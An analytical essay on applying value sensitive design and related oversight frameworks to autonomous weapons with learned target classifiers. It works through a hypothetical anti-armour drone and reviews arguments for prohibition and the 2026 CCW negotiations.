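Umbrello's thesis organises the work into four repeating phases: analysing the context, identifying values, formulating design requirements and testing prototypes. It also gives sample hierarchies that turn the principle of distinction into design requirements. One leads through the prevention of harm to testability, and then to validating the model, testing it against deliberate deception and monitoring it for drift in real time. Another leads through explicability to two feature-attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. These requirements name techniques but set no pass marks, so a team could meet the requirement for "adversarial testing" even if the drone performed badly. Umbrello leaves the detailed translation of values into requirements for a particular weapon to later research.

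For the example drone, a fuller cycle could begin with an army that wants to stop armoured columns on flat farmland in summer, against an enemy that jams radio links. The jamming conflicts with Umbrello's list, because real-time monitoring and remote override both need a link. The team must therefore rely more on protections built into the drone and on the decision to release it.

The team takes civilian protection as the value to be respected and derives from it the norm that the drone must not attack when there is doubt about the target. Doubt can arise in at least three ways. The classifier may give an intermediate probability. It may be confident about something unlike anything in its training data. Or it may label the vehicle correctly when the vehicle is an ambulance or has a family standing next to it. Only the first kind shows up in the classifier's output, so the team needs several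 requirements.

| Requirement | What engineers can verify | What learning leaves unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data coverage: no mistaken attack in 3,000 independent test encounters with civilian vehicles, including at least 300 with each common type | The number of encounters and their results | Whether the list of vehicle types and conditions is complete |
| Abstention: hold fire below a probability of 0.99, outside the tested camera angles and light, or when a second detector finds people or a red cross | That the drone follows these rules, given the numbers it receives | Whether 0.99 is accurate in new conditions, and what the second detector, which is also learned, fails to see |
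| Limits: stay in the approved area and stop after two hours | Almost everything, with ordinary software tests | Whether the area still resembles the test conditions |
| Records: save the picture, probability, position and classifier version for each attack and each decision to hold fire | That the records are complete and survive the drone | Why the classifier gave that probability |
| Withdrawal: ground every drone with the same classifier after one confirmed mistaken attack | That the order to ground them works | How far the flaw extends beyond the case that someone found |

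The figures in the first row are a compromise. With 300 encounters per type, the team can rule out an error rate above about 1 in 100 for that type, which is ten times the overall limit. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 for each of ten types, it would need about 30,000 encounters in total. A team that cannot collect that many should say so in the hierarchy.

A drone that always abstained from attacking would meet every constraint, so the design also promotes the value of military usefulness. The team picks the setting that stops the most armoured vehicles among those that meet the limit on mistaken attacks.

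The team would also find that nothing in the table deals with surrender. The crew of a closed tank may have decided to give up without showing any sign a camera could detect. Taken literally, the norm would then forbid the drone to attack any crewed vehicle, because it can never rule this out. The team could reply that doubt requires some positive reason to suspect surrender, which is roughly how soldiers have to treat it. But no requirement would make the drone notice even a white cloth in a hatch. The hierarchy at least makes this gap visible, and the people approving the drone would have to decide whether they can accept it.

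Waiting for stronger evidence before withdrawing the fleet puts more civilian lives at risk. Suppose the fleet has met 1,000 civilian vehicles and its true error rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. The probability of at least one mistaken attack is about 63%, so grounding the fleet after one would often be a false alarm. Waiting for three lowers the probability of a false alarm to about 8%, but the army has to accept two more mistaken attacks. Because civilian protection is a constraint and an unnecessary grounding reduces only military usefulness, the team chooses to ground the fleet after the first mistaken attack.

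That condition works only if someone looks for mistakes. A drone that destroys a harvester by mistake will record the target as a military vehicle with a probability of, say, 0.997. To find the error, the army must compare such records with later pictures, reports from villagers or visits to the site. If it does not check, it will not find the errors that would require it to ground the drones.

### When the drone moves to a new region

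Suppose that a year later the army sends the drone to a river valley where farmers harvest rice with machines that run on tracks. The use plan requires a new trial in each new region, so the drone first flies unarmed while observers identify the vehicles independently. It would have attacked nine of the 3,000 civilian vehicles it met, all of them tracked harvesters. The overall error rate is 3 in 1,000, which is over the limit. For the 150 harvesters it met, the rate is 6%.

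The commander can keep the drone unarmed without asking anyone, since people in the field may always restrict it. The engineers then edit the tracks out of the pictures and find that the classifier's probabilities drop, so it was probably relying on the tracks. Going back to an earlier version does not help, because none of them had ever seen a tracked harvester. The engineers can offer three remedies:

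- Keep the drone out of the valley until the harvest is over. The old test results stay valid for the old region, but the army loses the drone where it wants it.
- Add a written rule to hold fire at any tracked vehicle without a visible turret. This would also spare some troop carriers, and the drone would need another learned detector to find the turrets.
- Retrain the classifier with pictures of the harvesters. This may remove the error, but the engineers must repeat all the tests.

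Retraining is the clearest example of what engineers cannot verify in a weapon that learns. If the new version makes no mistakes with 150 harvesters it has not seen before, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 2% of such harvesters. If the drone meets ten new ones a day, it will take a month to reach the required 300, and the harvest may be over by then. The engineers will also have tested only for the mistake they found, and the next region may have a different machine that nobody has thought of.

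The engineers can predict how each remedy would change the error rates, and the commander knows what the mission would lose. Farmers and aid workers know which machines are on the roads and when. None of them should decide alone to arm the drone again, because the commander wants to use it, the manufacturer wants to sell it, and the farmers cannot see the secret test results. The officials who approved the first version are best placed to decide, after a new weapon review and with someone present whose job is to argue for the civilians. If they relax the limit because the valley is important, they are treating a respected value as a promoted one, and readers of the hierarchy will be able to see that.

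VSD does not determine who decides whether to deploy a weapon. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), who studied government data-sharing systems, are unsure whether the method can guide binding decisions to deploy a technology when values conflict and institutions must answer for the result. The problem is more serious for a weapon. VSD can give officials a record of reasons, but it cannot make them reject a drone they want.

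The new cycle should also study how people respond to the drone. Scholars warned that Covid-19 apps might give users a false sense of security and make them less careful about distancing, and Umbrello and van de Poel cite this warning to argue for trials that study behaviour as well as technical function. Commanders may respond to a safer drone in the same way. If better abstention cuts the error rate to a tenth of its previous level, but commanders then expose twenty times as many civilian vehicles to the drone, the number of mistaken attacks doubles. The team could meet every requirement in its table and still fail to protect civilians, unless it also limits how many of them the drone may encounter.

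### Has anyone completed such a process?

Boshuijzen-van Burken, one of the researchers behind the Australian survey, reviewed the literature on VSD and autonomous weapons for finished examples. Few publications described an actual VSD process. Most came from academics who had done the conceptual or empirical work but not the technical work, and none described a completed process for an autonomous system. Engineers may have used the method without publishing anything, especially on secret projects.

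Public records don't seem to describe any fielded autonomous weapon that went through a VSD process from start to finish. The Australian survey came closer than most work, but its machines were hypothetical. Umbrello's thesis also illustrates the method only on paper. Even the German health app is weak evidence that the adapted method works, because Umbrello and van de Poel applied it to an app that already existed.

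The usual length of weapon procurement may explain part of the gap. A team using VSD is meant to revisit its values after each technical result, but a military project can last so long that the people who analysed the values have moved to other jobs by the time there is something to test.

Armed forces sometimes redesign a weapon to satisfy a norm without calling the process value sensitive design. The Royal Air Force, for example, changed the Brimstone missile to let a person choose the target. That change offers little guidance to a team that wants a classifier to choose the target.

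## What do other design and oversight frameworks add?

VSD leaves two practical problems open for the example drone. Nobody can supervise it when an enemy jams its radio link, and VSD does not settle who must act when a requirement fails. Several other frameworks, mostly from the Netherlands and Australia, address these problems more directly. They differ considerably in how well people are expected to understand the classifier.

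### Checking what the drone did

Verdiesen's comprehensive human oversight framework is a grid. Its rows are the technical system, the people and organisations that use it, and the institutions that hold them to account. Its columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. For autonomous weapons, two cells in the "during" column were empty. The literature described no institution that oversees such a weapon in action, and the weapon's autonomy had replaced the control its operator would normally have.

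*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) uses the "glass box" method to try to fill these cells. Stakeholders first draw up a values hierarchy with requirements that can be checked, and observers then check whether the drone and its operators met them. Observers don't inspect the drone's software, because manufacturers often keep it secret and observers may not have the training to understand it. The method also assumes that nobody can contact the drone in flight.

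The case is an unarmed military surveillance drone. Before the flight, planners need a map and weather good enough for the camera. They also check three norms: the drone must stay in its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones, and avoid places where an enemy could interfere with it electronically. After the flight, a person compares the drone's actual path with the norms and enters any violation in a debriefing report, which can lead to changes in the norms for the next mission.

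Verdiesen and colleagues modelled both procedures as coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to the next when conditions are met. They did not fly a drone, and they call the model a "toy example". They also took the norms from existing Dutch military practice, so they did not test how to derive norms from values. The panel of 12 experts described earlier discussed values for an armed drone, but the researchers did not turn the results into norms that an observer could check.

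The method would suit the example drone's boundary and two-hour limit, because a position log shows whether the drone kept to them. It is harder to check whether the drone attacked a civilian vehicle, because its own records would repeat the classifier's mistake. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that observers could make slow checks at random intervals. Suppose the fleet carries out 50 strikes, two of them on harvesters, and inspectors visit ten of the sites at random. The probability that they find at least one mistake is:

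1 − (40/50 × 39/49) ≈ 36%

If they visit 25 sites, it rises to about 76%. A method that doesn't examine the model's internals therefore still needs people to visit sites, possibly in enemy territory.

Checking after landing is good enough for a surveillance drone, which at worst has taken pictures it should not have. An armed drone may have killed people by the time it lands, and nobody can intervene before then. For a weapon, the framework's requirement that the organisation write new norms for every new context is more useful. It forces someone to think about a new region before the drone flies there, though they could still overlook something, such as an unfamiliar farm machine.

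### Passing problems back to designers and lawmakers

A debriefing report achieves little unless it reaches someone with the authority to change the drone. To connect the people involved, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, describe four loops in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. Governance sets laws and principles. Design turns these into requirements and divides the work between people and machines. Development builds and tests the system, and operation configures and uses it. Each loop limits the faster ones inside it and uses feedback from them.

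VSD is one method a team could use in the design loop. Most of what TNO adds concerns the other loops. In development, for example, programmers should not decide for themselves how much a value counts. Setting the weight of 99 behind the example drone's 0.99 threshold is such a decision. If a programmer lowered it to 9 so that the drone missed fewer tanks, the change would have to go back to the design loop. Heijnen and colleagues also point out that people often neglect the period between development and use, when a unit sets the system up for a particular mission, and that this step lacks methods.

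One framework lists 15 methods and functions for controlling a system, with the time each takes to affect the system's behaviour. Eleven take more than a day, including choosing the training data and prohibiting use in cities. Only two work in under ten seconds, taking over by remote control and adjusting the level of automation, and both need an operator in contact with the system. In the framework's drone example, if an enemy jams the radio, people can control the drone only through decisions they made before takeoff.

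The loop requires more understanding of the learned component than the glass box does. Explainable AI is supposed to provide the feedback for three of the methods, including the choice of training data, so engineers would have to test the explanations too.

To illustrate the loop, Heijnen and colleagues imagine a city base under attack from car bombs. The commander installs rapid-fire guns at the gate, which a guard can order to fire at a vehicle even though bystanders may be close. Lawyers review the guns before use, and their review shapes the guard's display and training. Later incidents can lead to changes in the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines. Heijnen and colleagues don't specify how many incidents should lead to a change, or how soon. If engineers retrained a classifier every week, it would go through 52 versions between the meetings of a committee that met once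 a year.

Heijnen and colleagues were still preparing to test the methods on realistic cases when they published, so their chapter describes the loop but gives no evidence that it works.

### Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

Some of the same TNO researchers address which decisions a machine may take in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). Their definition of meaningful human control requires people to make every moral decision, though a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made. People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation than those who decide at the moment of action, who may have only seconds.

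Their team design patterns are reusable schemes for dividing tasks along these lines. Four of them could apply to the example drone:

| Pattern | What it would mean for the drone |
| --- | --- |
| A person watches the machine and takes over when a moral question arises | An operator needs a working radio link and enough time to recognise a harvester |
| A person decides in advance and the machine carries out the decision | The commander chooses the area, the period and the class of target, as now |
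| A person decides in advance and again just before the action | An operator approves each strike, which also needs a link |
| The machine recognises a moral question and leaves the decision to a person | The drone must notice a white flag or a family beside the vehicle, and hold fire if it cannot reach anyone |

The second pattern raises the question of when a machine is only carrying out a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine triggered by the sound of a certain type of ship has a less exact target, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat seems to decide for itself. The researchers see no clear boundary and leave individual cases to expert judgement.

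The example drone is similar to the uncrewed vessel. Van Diggelen and colleagues also exclude any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a classifier does this whenever it labels a vehicle. Read strictly, their definition rules out the drone. But they accept the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, when it operates in open water. They probably think people have settled the moral questions there by choosing the setting, which is harder to claim about farmland.

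They also ran an exercise with eight soldiers, using an unarmed dog-shaped robot. Each soldier walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. In the scenario, one team of three soldiers and five robots searched for victims while another gathered intelligence about possible attackers. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

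Several soldiers wanted control over the robots, but not if it meant approving many of their actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and show each robot's position and activity. In the workshop, the soldiers said that robots should only assist and that people would need a lot of training to work with them. One said that care should always come before speed.

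The exercise was a sensible way to find requirements, but it did not test the patterns. The team had not yet committed to any pattern and did not compare them. The soldiers judged how much control they felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. A proper test could give different teams different patterns and compare how many wrong labels each team catches. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend involving people who can represent civilians, but only soldiers took part.

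### Writing the commander's limits down in advance

If people have to make the moral decisions before takeoff, they need a way to make them carefully. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander records what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. It would list the permitted missions, terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal limits, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep.

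The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, and rehearse the mission in a simulator. It would slow down operations too fast for people to follow, such as a cyber attack, and speed up very slow ones, such as weeks of underwater surveillance. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, its commander should have to set out the justification in such a directive. The chapter doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

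The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt acknowledges that these directives have helped some people, including dementia patients, but that a large body of evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every possibility beforehand is very hard. A battlefield would present the same difficulties. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is snow or whether refugees are on the road, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than a commander could rehearse.

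Devitt replies that engineers can restrict an autonomous system more tightly than a hospital can restrict the course of an illness. A drone could hold fire in every combination of conditions that the directive does not cover, provided it can detect those conditions. Devitt's reply does not address another difference, which is that a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts them mostly for other people. Devitt mentions that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused or allowed something they think is wrong, but that risk is small compared with the one the farmers face.

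Retraining a learned component can change how a system applies a directive, although Devitt assumes that the system cannot change its mind about what it has agreed to. For example, if the directive permits attacks on "armoured military vehicles" only, retraining the drone's classifier can change which vehicles it attacks without anyone changing the document. A directive should therefore name the classifier's version and expire when engineers replace it. Devitt's suggested contents include the machine's weight, range and sensors, but not the software version or its error rates.

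The proposal would also require commanders to know the system's reasoning and halting conditions well and to be able to reason about probabilities. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it sees a truck when an enemy has put up cardboard wheels. Someone who signs without such knowledge, or whose staff gave them only part of the relevant information, would not be fully responsible. This agrees with the tracing condition, but few commanders may be able to meet that condition for a classifier that even its engineers only partly understand.

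Devitt's chapter presents the directive as a proposal and reports no trial. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that developers should build a commander's intent into the algorithm beforehand so that it does not have to stop for instructions. That seems workable for a boundary on a map, but it is much less clear how anyone would build in an aim such as stopping the tanks without turning the villagers against the army.

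### Requiring a process

Armies rarely build their own classifiers, so they also need a way to make contractors take values seriously. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, gives organisations a process. They explore how people will use a system, identify and rank its stakeholders' values, turn these into "ethical value requirements", and design the system to reduce the risk of failing to meet them. They must also record how each value led to the design. The standard applies to any kind of system and sets no minimum that the finished system must meet.

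*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* came out of a single workshop held by Australia's military research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group. It sorts the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and provides three tools. A checklist helps a team find ethical risks, and a matrix records how the team will treat each one. If the assessed risk is above a threshold, the contractor should also write a legal and ethical assurance plan, which the agency says can also inform weapon reviews.

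The plan is probably the most useful of the three for a weapon with learned components, because reviewers can use it to set requirements before the classifier exists. For example, they could require a minimum number of test encounters with each common type of civilian vehicle, though they would have to choose the number themselves.

The method has had more use than the other proposals, though not on an autonomous weapon. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it, an Air Force officer suggested applying the tools to the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed ones. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applies the method to an envisioned command and control system. Researchers have also used the method in developing Athena AI, software that helps soldiers identify civilians and protected objects. These cases show that teams can use the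 method, but they don't show that it makes a weapon safer.

The method does not represent the Australian government's views. The Department of Defence has since issued its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which does not list the method among its related documents. The policy requires an identifiable official to be accountable for an AI system at every stage of its life. Before handing the system to the next official, that person must document and accept its risks and limitations and pass the information on. This would help address the problem that programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders do not.

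The policy tells staff to get early legal advice about whether and when to hold a weapon review, "as required throughout the technology life cycle". It doesn't specify what kind of change should lead to another review. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls for a fixed trigger when someone updates, retrains or replaces a model that recommends targets. The American Directive 3000.09 does have a test for weapons, though its word "substantially" may be vague.

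The essay also proposes a low-effort measure that a unit could try immediately. Staff would flag every recommendation from a recently updated model. The flag would require more documentation and could lead to a review afterwards, but it would not stop a strike. The example drone makes no recommendations, so the commander would have to see the flag before releasing the drone.

### Which frameworks could replace part of VSD?

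| Framework | Learned behaviour | Opacity | Change after approval | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive human oversight | Compares results with norms, but needs independent evidence of what the drone hit | Leaves the model closed | Requires new norms for each new context | A computer model of procedures for an unarmed drone |
| TNO feedback loop | Keeps choices about values out of programmers' hands | Relies partly on explainable AI | Returns problems to designers and lawmakers, with no deadline | Described with an imaginary scenario, not tested |
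| Team design patterns | Give moral decisions to people, though the classifier's labels still affect them | Require people to have enough time and information | Leave the mutual adaptation of people and learning machines unsolved | A virtual exercise with eight soldiers that compared no patterns |
| Advance control directives | Set limits around the classifier | Require a commander who knows the system well | Could expire with each new version, if they name it | Proposed, not tested |
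| IEEE 7000 and the Australian method | Make teams record values, risks and tests | Ask for a documented trail, which need not explain the model | IEEE 7000 concentrates on development, while the Australian plan can inform later reviews | Australian method used on an envisioned command system and a decision aid |

IEEE 7000 could replace much of VSD's conceptual and empirical work because it covers many of the same tasks. It also produces documents that an outsider can audit, which an army may prefer when it has to check a contractor. The TNO loop could replace the part of the revised VSD method that continues design during use, because it specifies more clearly who should receive the feedback. Neither framework determines how many missed tanks designers should accept to avoid one mistaken attack, or gives the farmers a say they would not have had under VSD.

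The other frameworks work better as additions to VSD. Design patterns give a VSD team options to compare in its technical investigation. The oversight framework adds checks on what the finished weapon does. A directive turns the designers' use plan into limits that a particular commander must sign. The Australian assurance plan gives weapon reviewers evidence they can reject.

These additions could have mattered in the earlier rice valley case if the army had skipped the unarmed trial. Inspectors following the oversight framework might have discovered the problem with tracked harvesters, but only after the drone had destroyed some. The engineers would then have learned of it through the TNO loop. A directive that allowed flights only over the kind of farmland where engineers had tested the drone could have prevented the first attack, as long as someone recognised that rice fields were a different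 kind.

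## Should some learned weapons be prohibited rather than redesigned?

A design team that follows any of these frameworks normally assumes that the army will field the drone in some form. But many governments, campaigners and philosophers think that armies should not field certain weapons at all, for two main reasons that each support a different ban. One is that nobody can predict well enough what some weapons will do. The other is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it never makes a mistake.

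### When nobody can foresee a weapon's effects

The argument from unpredictability runs as follows:

1. A commander may release a weapon only if someone can foresee its effects well enough to judge whether the attack would respect distinction and proportionality.
2. For some weapons with learned components, nobody can do this in the places where the army wants to use them.
3. Armies should therefore not use those weapons.

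The first step has a basis in Additional Protocol I, which treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. The second step depends on evidence, and it creates a problem for VSD. A values hierarchy ends in requirements that engineers can test. If the results do not carry over to the place of use, passing the tests does not show that the weapon, or a redesign of it, protects civilians there. The weapon might still spare civilians in practice, but the argument puts the burden of proof on the army because the people who would suffer from a wrong guess never agreed to the risk.

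Two weapons can be equally accurate on average but differ in how predictable they are. Suppose drone A wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in each of ten regions. Drone B wrongly attacks only 1 in 10,000 in nine of the regions but about 1 in 110 in the tenth, and nobody knows which region that is. Both drones have the same average error rate. On roads with 200 civilian vehicles, drone A would average 0.2 mistaken attacks in any region, while drone B would average 0.02 in nine regions and 1.8 in the tenth.

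A defender of drone B could correctly reply that its commander should also expect 0.2 mistaken attacks, since the region might be any of the ten, and that proportionality concerns expected harm. But the commander knows this average only because the example gives it. An army that has never tested the drone in the tenth region knows neither the error rate there nor the average across all ten.

The argument also needs a standard for how much foresight is enough. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, one delegation pointed out that the law requires a judgement in advance and not "perfect prediction". Gunners cannot predict perfectly either. The argument is therefore strongest against a drone whose classifier keeps learning in flight, because the classifier may have changed between testing and the attack. It is weaker against a frozen classifier used over ground where engineers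 have tested it thoroughly.

To justify banning a whole kind of weapon, supporters would need to show that good test results repeatedly fail to hold in new places and that limiting where armies use the weapon does not solve the problem. Shaya's radar experiments support the first point but do not address whether such limits work.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

Unpredictability is part of the position on autonomous weapons that the ICRC published in 2021. The ICRC wants two prohibitions, and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

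| ICRC proposal | What it covers | The example drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit | Weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects | Covered in the rice valley before new trials, debatable over tested farmland |
| Prohibit | Weapons designed or used to apply force against people | Probably not covered, because it targets vehicles, although their crews may die |
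| Restrict targets | For example, only objects that are military objectives by nature | Mostly complies, apart from the classifier's mistakes |
| Restrict time, area and scale | Limits that let a person exercise judgement and control over a specific attack | Has limits, but nobody judges each attack |
| Restrict situations | For example, only places without civilians | Fails over farmland |
| Require supervision | People can intervene and switch the weapon off in time | Fails when an enemy jams the radio link |

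The phrase "designed or used" means the same drone could be lawful over one region and prohibited over another. The ICRC does not want to ban autonomy itself, so a ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea could stay in service if people supervised it.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise considers adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its context of use a key part of meaningful human control. It also wants states to turn measures that prevent harm into legal requirements.

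### Dignity and the perfectly reliable weapon

The ICRC's second prohibition, on targeting people, rests partly on a moral argument that does not depend on error rates. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. On this view, anyone about to kill a person should at least be able to recognise them as a person and hold back. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a profile cannot do this, whereas Scharre's sniper team did so with the girl herding goats.

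The dignity argument would still apply to a weapon that always recognised enemy soldiers, never harmed a civilian and stopped as soon as someone surrendered, but the argument from unpredictability would not. If an interceptor targets only missiles but drops debris in places nobody can foresee, the argument from unpredictability applies and the dignity argument does not.

Critics reply that war has never met this standard. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot bombed a compound without seeing who was inside, and gunners rarely see the people their shells kill. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone at least considered that compound and could have spared it. Although the example drone looks for vehicles, this answer also counts against it, because nobody considers the particular crew it kills.

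A harder objection to the dignity argument is that people under attack may care more about surviving than about who or what decides. If a machine did kill fewer people, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. The argument seems stronger as a reason to require a human decision where one is possible than as a reason to accept many more deaths.

Flight tests cannot settle the dispute over human dignity. Verdiesen's respondents thought that a human-operated drone showed more respect for dignity than an autonomous one, but a common moral view can be wrong. Supporters of the dignity argument need to explain what a human decision adds, and why its absence makes autonomous weapons wrong but not most artillery. Umbrello, who defends some autonomous weapons, includes their effects on human dignity among the "convincing arguments" against them but does not discuss dignity further.

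### Is autonomy the wrong thing to prohibit?

Umbrello thinks a ban should target specific types of weapon rather than "autonomy per se", with separate rules for ground, air and naval weapons, but admits that narrow categories would make a ban easier to evade.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a useful comparison. It bans weapons that scatter many small explosives, but exempts those with fewer than ten explosives if each explosive weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. A manufacturer can therefore redesign a prohibited weapon into a permitted one. This is reasonable if the exempt weapons are much safer for civilians, but it encourages manufacturers to do only what the exemption requires.

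A rule like this would be harder to enforce for learned components. An inspector can count and weigh explosives, but two drones with identical hardware may differ only in their classifiers' parameters. The inspector would need test results from the places where the army plans to use each drone.

Umbrello's objection is persuasive against a ban on all autonomy, which would cover missile defences, but it does not count against the ICRC's proposal, which sorts weapons by predictability and target. Umbrello suggests a similar criterion, which is whether designers have made a weapon as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people responsible for it. If they have not, Umbrello considers deploying it unlawful and sees this as a possible basis for a ban.

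To justify sorting weapons by land, air and sea, Umbrello would need evidence that weapons in the same group are about equally predictable. The example drone and the F-16's satellite-guided bombs are both air weapons, but they differ greatly in predictability.

### Could better weapons spare civilians?

Some opponents of prohibition argue that it would lead to more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they do not act out of fear or anger. Russia told a UN meeting in September that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, but offered no figures, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

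Anyone who claims that a learned weapon reduces harm to civilians would have to compare it with what the army would otherwise have used. Suppose artillery harms civilians in 3% of missions and an autonomous drone does so in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 765 comparable missions with each weapon, and they would have to find out who was harmed in every mission. Even then, a lower rate per mission might not mean fewer deaths if commanders attacked more often.

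An army with such evidence for a particular setting would have largely shown that the drone is predictable there, so the ICRC's first prohibition might no longer apply. The hope of safer weapons is therefore a weak objection to prohibiting unpredictable ones, but a better objection to banning every weapon with a learned component.

Defenders can still worry that a ban would stop the research that makes weapons predictable. India raised a related concern at the same United Nations meeting, opposing rules that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. The effect on research would depend largely on the ban's wording, since a ban on use would still allow unarmed trials, while a ban on development might not.

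### Does ethical design make weapons respectable?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to the whole idea of ethics by design, partly on the grounds that designers turn moral questions into engineering questions. The example drone illustrates this. Its values hierarchy starts with an army that wants to stop armoured columns, and turns the protection of civilians into a threshold of 0.99 and a requirement of 3,000 test encounters. The team doesn't have to ask at any level whether the army should be fighting this war, or whether anyone should kill these crews.

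The other part of the argument is that ethical design gives weapons legitimacy. Officials can cite the hierarchy, the consultations and the test records as evidence that the drone is ethical, and people who still oppose it may seem unreasonable. In the Australian survey, participants who opposed autonomous weapons still had to help design them, so officials could cite their choices as public input.

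Supporters of VSD have a good answer to the first part. A drone designed without a values hierarchy also has a threshold, perhaps one that a programmer chose without telling anyone. This answer is weaker against the second part, because officials can use the written hierarchy to reassure the public.

Supporters can also argue that states will build these weapons anyway, so it is better to build them carefully. That may be true in a particular case, but the prediction can be self-fulfilling, because ethical design may persuade reluctant engineers and lawmakers to support a drone they would otherwise have rejected.

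Researchers could test whether an ethical design process makes a weapon seem more legitimate by showing two groups of people the same drone and test results, and telling only one group that the drone had gone through such a process. If that group supported the drone more, the process would be giving it legitimacy that the results did not justify. Records of how often ethical design had stopped or restricted a weapon would be even more useful.

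### Could a design team refuse?

VSD includes ways to refuse a design. One of the methods in Friedman's collection is "value dams and flows". Designers first remove value dams, which are features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if those stakeholders are a small minority. Among the remaining options, they favour value flows, which are features that many stakeholders like. This order prevents a majority from outvoting a minority with a strong objection.

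For the example drone, attacking without a person's approval is the obvious candidate for a value dam. In the Australian survey, 33% of participants opposed autonomous systems that can select and attack targets. A design team might remove any feature that at least 5% of stakeholders strongly oppose. If its stakeholders were similar to the survey participants, the team would exclude this feature even if only 16% of the opponents felt strongly.

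The drone would then need an operator to approve each attack. But some soldiers may strongly oppose a weapon that stops working when an enemy jams its radio link. If they also make up 5% of the stakeholders, the team must exclude that version too. With no acceptable version left, the team should recommend not building the drone.

An army could easily avoid this result. The design team decides who counts as a stakeholder and how much opposition is enough, and could raise the threshold from 5% to 40%. The team can also seldom consult the civilians under the drone, who have the most reason to object. A value dam has a moral weakness too, because it gives a small group a veto whether or not its reasons are good.

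A defence programme would probably not accept a value dam that ended the programme, because its staff have a budget and orders to meet a military need. In Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force did give up the mode in which Brimstone missiles find their own targets, but only because it broke British rules of engagement. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. In both cases the restriction came from outside the design team. A design team can argue for refusal and record who overruled it, but an army is more likely to comply if the law prohibits the weapon.

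### What states agreed in 2026

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and many states want a similar protocol for autonomous weapons. On 4 September, the convention's expert group adopted non-binding elements meant to prepare for the next stage. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure that weapons comply with the law. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

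The requirement about understanding became weaker late in the talks. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the day before adoption, the chair explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the revised text asked states to ensure only that the effects "can be understood". It matters who must be able to understand them and when, because what an engineer discovers later does not help a commander who has to decide now.

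Predictability had been disputed for some time. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes calls in January to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and a complaint that the draft no longer included wording on predictability.

States had also disagreed about human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected in 2025 to treating "human judgment and control" as a single standard, because states could interpret it differently. Austria replied that existing law links control to predictability. After the adoption, the United States praised the paragraphs that explain the two concepts.

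The most important gap for learned components is how to handle changes after approval. France told the September meeting that the elements lacked rules on legal reviews of modified weapons, on weapons that alter their own mission parameters, and on technical details of testing. The United States agreed that states needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications. The elements therefore do not settle whether retraining the drone's classifier should lead to a new weapon review. The chair had also replaced words such as "substantially" in the draft with "material" because he considered them ambiguous. The same criticism applies to the American Directive 3000.09.

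Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements set no new legal standard.

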